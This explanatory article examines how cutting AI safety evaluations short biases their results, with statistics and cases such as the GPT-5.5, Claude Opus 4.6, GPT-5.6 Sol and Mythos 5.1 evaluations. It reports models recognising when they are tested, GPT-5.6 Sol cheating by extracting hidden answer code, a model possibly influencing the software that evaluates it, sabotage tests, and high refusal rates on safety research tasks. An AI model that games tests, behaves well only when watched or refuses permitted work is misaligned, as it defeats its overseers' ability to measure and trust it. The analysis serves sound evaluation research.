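# Bias from stopping AI safety evaluations early for non-scientific reasons

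## What counts as stopping a safety evaluation early for a non-scientific reason?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how much it helps people do something dangerous. AI companies, government institutes and independent non-profits run these tests, often in the last weeks before a company releases a new model. Many evaluations start with a plan that sets the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task and the number of days. Sometimes testing ends before the plan is complete because the money runs out, the release date arrives, the company withdraws access or a manager stops the work. These reasons are non-scientific because nobody has concluded from the evidence that the question is settled.

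The standard view in medicine is that stopping a study early for a non-scientific reason introduces little bias. *Early Stopping Bias*, an entry in the online reference work Catalog of Bias, lists lost funding and slow recruitment among the reasons for stopping that are unlikely to bias a trial. This view holds only if the decision to stop had nothing to do with the findings. How often AI evaluations meet this condition is disputed.

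### The tests, the testers and the decisions

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the methods of the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Automated question sets, which another language model grades, cost the least. In agent evaluations, the model uses software tools to complete a longer task, such as finding a hidden piece of text (a "flag") on a target computer. In red teaming, experts spend time probing the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people using the AI with people using only existing tools such as internet search. The institute expected light automated testing to take a few days and the most thorough testing to take several weeks, so a shortage of time affects red teaming and human studies most.

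Other tests look at behaviour rather than ability, such as whether a model lies or does things nobody asked it to do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers may respond to bad behaviour by disclosing it or postponing a release. If a model looks very capable in hacking or biology, they may make the public version refuse certain requests. Several companies have written rules in advance that require stronger security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Under such a rule, a score that understates the model's ability can mean that these safeguards are not applied when they should be.

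Companies do much of the testing themselves. There are few outside evaluators, and NPR reports one estimate of some dozens of organisations worldwide. Governments have their own institutes, and NAAIMES (2026) describes an international network linking the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the period when they can use it is called the access window.

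### A plan, a number and its uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model can break into a practice computer. The evaluator decides beforehand on 400 attempts, or runs. This is the planned endpoint, which could also be a number of participants, tasks or days. The model succeeds in 80 runs, so the estimate is 20%. Suppose this is also the true rate.

The evaluator doesn't know that, and has to allow for luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value about 95% of the time if the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times. For a success rate p from n runs, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 16% to 24%. Precision is how narrow this interval is. More runs improve it, but halving the interval's width takes four times as many.

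Bias is a systematic difference between the average estimate and the true value, and more data of the same kind don't remove it. If the true success rate is 20% but the scoring program marks every fourth success as a failure, the estimate settles around 15%. With 400 runs, the interval goes from about 11.5% to 18.5% and excludes the true rate. With 1,600 runs, it narrows to about 13% to 17% but is still centered on 15%.

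It also matters what the 20% is a percentage of. The exact quantity that an evaluation sets out to estimate is called its estimand, a term from medical statistics. In *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022) checked 255 trials and found none that clearly stated every part of its estimand. They give the example of a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The trialists estimated the effect on a blood sugar measure in two ways. The difference was 0.09 percentage points regardless of what the patients actually did, and 0.18 if every patient had kept to the treatment and taken nothing extra. Neither figure is a mistake, because they estimate different quantities.

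AI tests have a version of the same problem. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring accuracy on the fixed set when comparing two models on the same questions, and accuracy on the wider population when the questions represent a whole kind of task.

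Choosing whether the score describes only the tasks tested or all tasks of that kind changes its uncertainty, even when the score stays the same. Suppose the 400 runs are spread over 40 tasks, ten runs each, and the model succeeds half the time on ten easy tasks and 10% of the time on thirty hard ones. The average is still 20%. The margin of error is roughly 3.5 points either way for those 40 tasks, but roughly 6.5 points for all tasks of that kind, because another 40 might have been easier or harder.

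### Scientific and non-scientific reasons

Medical trials can stop early for three accepted scientific reasons: the treatment clearly works, it clearly does harm, or the data so far make it unlikely that the trial will ever show a benefit (trialists call this futility). All three reasons come from looking at the results as they accumulate.

AI evaluators can stop on similar grounds. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all may reasonably stop once the model has done it convincingly. The AI Security Institute's tool optstop ends sampling when the interval around a score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs through its full budget. Stopping early in this way saves runs and is part of the plan.

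A non-scientific reason is anything other than what the evidence shows, such as funding, a release date, lost access, departing staff, a legal order or a management decision. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, gives a medical example. In January 2000, supply problems forced a temporary nationwide change in one component of a childhood vaccine. The investigators ended their trial because the replacement caused different local reactions, not because of anything in their data. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a developer replacing the model with a newer version halfway through testing.

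Stopping an evaluation for a non-scientific reason can still cause bias, because the timing may be connected to the results. An independent stop is one whose timing carries no information about the results, seen or unseen. The timing of a results-related stop depends, openly or not, on the results or on something that also affects them. Suppose an evaluation runs out of money in June. If the grant simply ended in June, the stop is independent. If the money ran out sooner than expected because successful runs took longer and used more computing power than failed ones, the stop is results-related, even if nobody had looked at any scores.

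### Curtailed, compressed and cancelled evaluations

Complaints about "rushed" or "shortened" testing conflate several situations. A curtailed evaluation stopped before its planned endpoint. A compressed evaluation had less time or budget from the start than its evaluators consider adequate. A cancelled evaluation is one that people expected but that never began, or one whose results never appeared, like the US government red-teaming exercise described in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

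One evaluation can fall under two of these headings. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got four days. Going from 20 days to five is compression, and losing the fifth day is a small curtailment.

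Only curtailment is early stopping in the strict sense, because an evaluation stops early only if it has begun and ends before its planned end. The statistical worry about early stopping is that the results so far may influence whether more are collected. This need not happen in a compressed evaluation, which can run exactly to a plan that was too small. An evaluation cancelled before it began has no estimate to bias, but such cancellations can still bias the public record if companies tend to cancel the evaluations they expect to go badly.

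The US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov makes part of the same distinction. Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015) explain in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* that a "terminated" trial stopped early and will not resume, while a "withdrawn" trial stopped before anyone enrolled. Neither label applies to a trial that was designed too small.

### Hard cases

A budget cut is a non-scientific reason to stop an evaluation, but the decision may still depend on the results if the person who made it had seen them. A manager who has seen a reassuring score may feel that the money would do more good elsewhere, and may not notice the connection. For medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* classes stops for reasons "apparently independent of trial findings" as unlikely to introduce bias, but it also says that reports of such trials should state whether anyone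 analysed the data midway and whether the funder could see the outcome. It is sensible to classify the manager's reason as non-scientific but treat the stop as results-related unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a budget decision dated before the first scores came in.

**A developer may stop testing because it already assumes the model has crossed the danger threshold.** In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Stopping is scientific if the runs so far have shown the ability beyond reasonable doubt. If they have shown little and the company would rather not argue over whether the model crosses the threshold, it is stopping for a management reason. That may be a good reason, since the safeguards are applied anyway, but the measurement is still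 missing, and a score from the unfinished test is poor evidence that the model was weak.

Sometimes the assumption rests on evidence from outside the evaluation, such as tests of a similar model. Medical researchers disagree about whether stopping a trial because of outside evidence counts as stopping for a scientific reason. Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, say it does, whereas Williams and colleagues group it with funding and recruitment, as a reason from outside the trial's own data. If a non-scientific reason is any reason other than what the evidence shows, Yerunkar and colleagues' classification fits better, because that definition doesn't require the evidence to come from the evaluation itself.

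How to classify a halt after a security incident depends largely on who or what caused the incident. If a burglar steals the evaluator's laptops, the stop is non-scientific and, as far as anyone can tell, independent of the results. If the model under test escaped its test environment and got into other people's computers, lawyers may order the same halt, but the model's ability and behaviour, which the evaluation was measuring, triggered it. This is close to stopping a clinical trial for harm. The halt is related to the results whatever the official reason, and the incident belongs among the findings.

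An evaluator who stops because its tests can no longer give reliable evidence has a scientific reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the evaluator Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and noticed that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, meaning whether its behaviour really follows its developers' intentions. Stopping for this reason resembles stopping a trial for futility, except that a futile trial still measures what it is meant to measure, even though the result is disappointing. Here the tests themselves had failed, so finishing the remaining runs would not have made the result reliable.

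### What an early stop can damage

Suppose the evaluation in the earlier example, with 40 tasks and a true average of 20%, stops after 100 of its 400 runs. How much this harms the estimate depends on which 100 runs were completed and why the evaluation stopped.

If the runs were in random order and the evaluation stopped because the grant expired, the estimate is less precise but still right on average. A result of 20% would have an interval of about 12% to 28%, which may be too wide to tell whether the model is over a threshold of, say, 25%.

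Results are biased if a manager checks the score after 100 runs and ends the evaluation whenever there are fewer than 20 successes. Across many such evaluations with a true success rate of 20%, the average rate in those the manager stops early will be between 16% and 17%. Averaging over more of these shortened evaluations would not bring the figure closer to 20%.

The third possibility is a changed estimand. If the evaluator began with the ten easy tasks, the 100 runs will give a score of about 50%. Nobody looked at the results early, and the decision to stop may have been independent of them. The 50% is accurate for the ten easy tasks, but the evaluation was meant to measure performance on all 40.

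Something similar can happen with elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated adjustment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that assessments might not bring out everything a system can do. If elicitation ends after four days, the score measures what the model does after four days of elicitation, and a thousand more runs with the same prompts only make that measurement more precise. A company deciding on safeguards usually wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model over months. As an answer to that question, the four-day score is biased, and probably too low.

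## How often are AI safety evaluations cut short, and why?

Nobody knows what share of AI safety evaluations end early. The public record consists of documents in which a developer or evaluator happened to mention how long testing lasted, and news reports that rely heavily on unnamed sources. Outside evaluators typically get a few days to three weeks with a new model, which many consider too little. Most known cases are therefore compressed evaluations. Proven cases of an evaluation being cut short are much rarer, largely because evaluators seldom publish their plans. SecureBio's evaluation of Astra is unusual because both its planned and actual lengths are on record.

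### How long outside evaluators get with a new model

Developers describe a new model and its test results in a document called a system card, and some evaluators publish their own reports. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, lists 13 reports from between March 2023 and November 2025 on its *Evaluation reports* page. It produced ten of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so no company could limit METR's time with them.

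miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published access windows up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to go back to the originals. The figures for three evaluations match the original documents: OpenAI's system card for o3, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Where the table below names miclchen, the figure is second-hand.

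Fewer dated testing periods are available for later models. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, including access to the model's raw reasoning, but gives no dates. In September a British government spokesperson told IT Pro that the AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but did not say for how long (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

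| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen, quoting METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; miclchen, quoting METR |
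| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
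| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR |
| Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | NPR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AI Security Institute | No access before release | IT Pro |

Every period stated in the table is shorter than AEF-1's 20 business days, but the periods have not steadily shortened. METR had six days with o1-preview, three weeks with GPT-5 eleven months later, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models went from less than a week to eight days and then to three working days. These figures are too few, and the evaluators' work too varied, to establish a trend.

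The figures are also hard to compare because some count calendar days and others working days. METR's six days with o1-preview ran from a Tuesday to the following Monday and included five weekdays. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 match if OpenAI counted working days, but neither organisation says so.

Evaluators may also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. According to miclchen, METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had the model for four weeks before release but describes three weeks of work. An evaluator needs some of the remaining time to write up its findings, and the developer needs time to act on them.

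The model may also change during the testing window. According to METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint would be the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

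Apart from passages about the early checkpoint, all the results in METR's report were collected after the bug warning. The evaluation lasted two weeks, but METR had only about two days to collect those results before sending the draft, and about a week before publishing. The earlier days were still useful because METR could prepare its tools and learn how the model behaved. But a reader who sees "two weeks" will probably assume that METR tested the publicly released model for that long.

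### The *Financial Times* report on OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarise the report. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved in the work said it had become less thorough and lacked resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

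OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This takes custom data, extra training and outside experts, and the newspaper found that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. For the newer models, these evaluations were cancelled. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then went on developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

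OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard required the specially trained versions. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI defended the quality of its testing and did not dispute that the time had fallen.

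Automation justifies shorter testing better for some tests than for others. A language model can now grade overnight the thousands of answers that a company once paid people to grade, but red teaming and human uplift studies still depend on people's time. Little was lost if OpenAI saved its time on the automated tests, but faster grading doesn't make up for less time spent on red teaming or uplift studies. The published accounts don't show which tests OpenAI shortened.

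The six months and the few days probably don't measure the same thing either. miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's release but never said how long any of them had access. The six months may be the length of the whole testing programme, while the "days" are the time some individual testers got. METR had 15 days with o3, so not every tester was limited to a few days. Testing time probably did drop, since people inside the process described it and OpenAI didn't deny it, but the size of the drop is much less certain.

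### Why evaluators run short of time

By July 2026, complaints of this kind involved more than one company. That month, some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped their usage. They reached the cap quickly, so they couldn't test for full days.

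Cost also constrains evaluations, because more capable models need longer and harder tests, which use more computing power. Axios gives the example of EquiStamp, an evaluation company asked to build a harder version of a well-known hacking test. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

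Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a more basic explanation. Developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes the short windows, limited connections and costly tests to this dependence. An evaluator can ask for two more weeks but has no leverage, because the release will go ahead anyway and the developer can choose someone else next time. Chan's account fits the record fairly well, and it implies that better tests or more money would solve only part of the problem.

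Developers' own evaluators run short of time as well. Anthropic reports that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software testing it and to analyse the results, because they were under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad intentions could use this access to influence its own evaluation. The company judged the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in this model. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because some of the evidence may have come from software the model had helped repair.

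Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, questions the focus on the weeks before release, arguing that outside evaluators should start earlier because a capable model with bad goals could already do harm during training or internal testing. Earlier access would also ease some of the time pressure before release, but it would worsen the problem METR had in November 2025, since a model in training changes constantly.

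### Unfinished work on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

The AI Security Institute could not complete one part of its work on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final version of the model's safeguards worked. OpenAI says that it had fixed an earlier problem, and that outside testers working for it confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious attempts to get around the hacking safeguards.

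Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for this, which is a fair description of the evidence. OpenAI's tests may well have been sound, but there is no independent confirmation for the version that people use. The institute's earlier findings remain valid for the version it tested, but the public got a different set of safeguards, so this is mainly a changed estimand.

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. Apollo tests whether models deceive people or pursue goals of their own. It received one early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, which left at most eight working days for testing the second checkpoint. miclchen adds that, according to Apollo, the actual testing window was shorter than the gap between the dates.

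In a joint statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo and Anthropic report that Apollo's preliminary tests found no instances of egregious misalignment. They also report that the model often remarked on being tested, as section 1 mentioned. A model that believes it is being tested may behave well for that reason, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Learning much more would have required substantial further experiments, which Apollo expected to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic write that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

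The model's awareness of being tested contributed to this decision by making the existing tests uninformative. The shortage of time also mattered, because with several more weeks Apollo could have tried to build tests that the model would not recognise. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded, since evaluators have no reliable method for this yet.

If the model had shown no sign of recognising the tests, Apollo would probably have given an assessment in the days available. With two months and the same model, Apollo might have given one, or it might have reported that its new tests had failed as well. The model's awareness looks like the main cause, and the release date kept Apollo from trying to overcome it. In the terms of section 1, Apollo had a scientific reason for stopping its existing tests and a non-scientific reason for not building better ones.

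The AI Security Institute tested the same model for three working days and did publish findings, also in Anthropic's system card. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it for such work, and found no instances of sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for another predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

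Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated much less often in the institute's tests than in Apollo's, possibly because the two used different scenarios and may have tested different checkpoints. In the institute's tests, it did so in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But it was better at recognising tests. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, against 62% and 72% for the older models.

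Three days were therefore enough for a limited conclusion about one kind of behaviour. The institute acknowledged that it had tried only a few sabotage scenarios, hadn't tested other kinds of risk, and couldn't rule out that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo faced the same problem and considered it serious enough to withhold any verdict. Both positions are defensible, because the institute gave readers a limited finding they could use, while Apollo avoided a reassuring statement that readers might quote without its caveats.

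More time may not fix an evaluation if the problem is the model's own behavior. METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate came to about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It could still judge from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. More runs of the same tasks would have narrowed each estimate but not shown which one to use.

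### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had declined to submit it to the AI Security Institute for testing, although it had given access to similar American organisations. The institute's evaluation therefore did not take place at all, rather than being cut short. According to IT Pro, this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. It had tested an earlier Mythos model in the spring.

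Anthropic did not explain the decision to IT Pro. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the company had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". In its announcement, which enikos.gr quotes in Greek, Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners as soon as possible. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

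On 24 September, Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partner countries received the models. In Bloomberg's account, published by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report.

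Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) says the White House's request covered these models. The White House formally asked for a delay rather than a ban, but a delay that lasts past the release date prevents pre-release testing just as a refusal would.

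The senior official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems inconsistent with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute had tested before its release a few weeks earlier. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra first, or perhaps the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested. It is also unclear whether the request is why Mythos 5.1 went untested in Britain. Mint says that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far", but it is inferring this from the timing.

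The US government had been tightening its control over new models since early summer. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. That month President Trump also signed an order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said at the time that no such process existed yet, although the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release. Developers therefore had reason to be careful about sending a new model abroad, whether or not anyone had formally told them to wait.

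The British government played down the loss. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it still tested models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", citing GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator with limited staff should spend its time on the models most likely to bring new dangers. But the institute hadn't chosen to skip Mythos 5.1, and it is hard to know before testing whether a new version is a minor update.

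The Trump administration soon withdrew the request, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October cited by Reuters in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access, so later evaluations could go ahead, but it was too late for pre-release tests of models already on the market.

If the White House made the request because it was worried about computer security, it had most reason to hold back the models that were best at hacking, which is one of the abilities the institute measures. The most capable models would then be more likely to be missing from the set of evaluations, which would understate what AI models in general can do even if every evaluation in it were accurate.

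### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Public information doesn't show how often evaluations are cut short, because it doesn't include how many began, how much testing was planned for each, or when each stopped. miclchen includes only models with a stated testing duration, and warns that many others had outside testing of undisclosed length.

Suppose outsiders carried out 100 evaluations of unreleased models but disclosed enough about only 12 to show whether they stopped before their planned endpoint, and one of those 12 did. That is about 8%. The true share for all 100 could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 88 stopped early, to 89%, if all of them did. The 8% would be a reasonable estimate for the whole group only if the evaluators who disclosed their timetables were typical of the rest.

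Published reports may not accurately show how often evaluations are cut short, and the bias could go in either direction. An evaluator who had very little time may mention it to warn readers, which would make short evaluation periods look more common than they are. Other evaluators may keep quiet because they want access to the next model. Confidentiality agreements can also limit what evaluators disclose. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

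Even when a report discloses how long an evaluation lasted, readers can rarely tell whether it was cut short. The AI Security Institute spent three working days on Claude Opus 4.6. The published findings would look the same whether it had planned three days and completed a perhaps compressed evaluation, or had planned ten and dropped most of the planned work.

Cancelled evaluations are the hardest to count. The lack of a British test of Mythos 5.1 was noticeable because the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models, and because a newspaper and a parliamentary committee took an interest. When a developer turns down a small non-profit that has never tested its models, there is usually no earlier report to compare with and no public body asking questions.

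## If the stop has nothing to do with the results, is the conclusion still sound?

When an evaluation stops early for a reason unconnected with its results, its estimate is still right on average but less precise. An evaluator who has found something dangerous can usually still say so, but if they have found nothing, each missed run weakens their claim that there is nothing dangerous to find.

Catalog of Bias gives no argument for the standard view that stops unrelated to the results cause little bias, presumably because statisticians consider it obvious. The argument is short and shows what must be true for that view to hold.

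### Why the average stays right

A run is a failure if the model does the dangerous thing the evaluator is looking for, and p is the true failure rate. Each run gets a score X, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p. The evaluator completes N runs, and the observed failure rate is the sum of their scores divided by N.

Suppose the evaluation stops after n runs. If N is independent of the scores, learning that N = n doesn't change the probability that any particular run was a failure. The expected score of each run is still p, the expected total is np, and therefore

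E[(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n | N = n] = np/n = p.

This holds whether the evaluation stopped after 10 runs or 190, so it also holds on average over all the points where it might have stopped. The evaluator doesn't need to know how likely a budget cut was.

*Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) illustrates the same principle with researchers who apply for a grant to study 100 patients on each of two treatments. If the chance of getting the grant is unrelated to how well the treatments work, the sample size carries no information about the treatments. Researchers who get the money should therefore analyse their 100 patients per group as if that number had always been certain. Most curtailed evaluations are less clear-cut than this example. A funder decides on a grant before any results exist, but a budget cut halfway through comes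 after some results are in, and somebody may have seen them.

Molenberghs, Kenward and colleagues (2014) treat the question more generally in *On Random Sample Size, Ignorability, Ancillarity, Completeness, Separability, and Degeneracy*. In their analysis, the ordinary average is exactly unbiased only if the sample size depends neither on the data already collected nor on the data still to come. They also show that when the sample size N is unpredictable, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the average of 1/N, which is larger than 1 divided by the average N. An evaluation with an equal chance of ending after 60 or 200 runs will complete 130 on average, but its long-run precision is that of an evaluation with a fixed 92 runs. An evaluator who ended up with 60 runs should still report the precision of 60.

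The proof depends on three premises. The most obvious is that the stop is independent of the results. The manager in section 1 violated this premise by ending evaluations only after low scores, and the next section covers less visible violations.

The tasks must also come in random order. Otherwise the expected score of the completed runs is the failure rate on whichever tasks came first, rather than p, as with the ten easy tasks in section 1. Many evaluators have a practical reason to begin with the easy tasks, since these are cheap to run and show whether the test software works. An evaluation can therefore violate this premise even if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the results.

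Finally, the failure rate must be stable over the evaluation. It won't be if the developer supplies a new checkpoint halfway through, or if the evaluators get better at drawing out the model's abilities as they go. The first 60 runs then measure something different from what all 200 would have. This premise is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice, because a red team keeps learning how the model works even when the tasks are in random order.

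### Stopping at 60 runs instead of 200

Suppose all three premises hold. An evaluator plans 200 runs, a budget cut ends the work after 60, and there were no failures.

The confidence interval formula from section 1 is useless here. With an observed rate of zero, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if 60 clean runs had proved that the model never fails. Statisticians instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

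(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 runs the upper bound is about 1.5%, and for 60 runs it is about 4.9%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the statistician James Hanley published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Some surgeons at the time were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. For 60 runs, the rule gives 5%, close to the exact 4.9%.

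An upper bound of 4.9% means that 60 runs without a failure are too few to rule out failure rates below 4.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. It isn't an estimate of how often the model fails, and the true rate may well be zero.

The same formula gives the chance that a dangerous model will pass. If the true failure rate is 2%, the probability of seeing no failures in all 200 runs is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Stopping at 60 runs because of the budget cut raises that probability to 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

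| Completed runs, no failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 2% | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 37% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 47% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% | 61% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% | 90% |

The right-hand column shows that even the full evaluation was not very good at detecting rare failures. Large public tests have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 requests, compared with 299 for a failure rate of 1%.

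All these figures assume that the runs are independent. But evaluators often run a model on the same task several times, and a model that handles a task safely once will tend to do so again. Ten runs on each of six tasks therefore provide less evidence than one run on each of 60. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, accounting for repeated runs can more than triple the standard error.

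When tasks are attempted more than once, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from task to task. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.1, which is fairly modest, the upper bound on the failure rate for 20 tasks with ten attempts each and no failures is about 2.1% instead of 1.5%. For six such tasks, it is about 7% instead of 4.9%. Repeated attempts don't bias the average, but ignoring them makes both the full and the shortened evaluation look more precise than they are.

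### Why small comparisons exaggerate

Many evaluations compare two things, such as a new model and its predecessor. The statistical power of such a comparison is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A difference usually counts as detected if it is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

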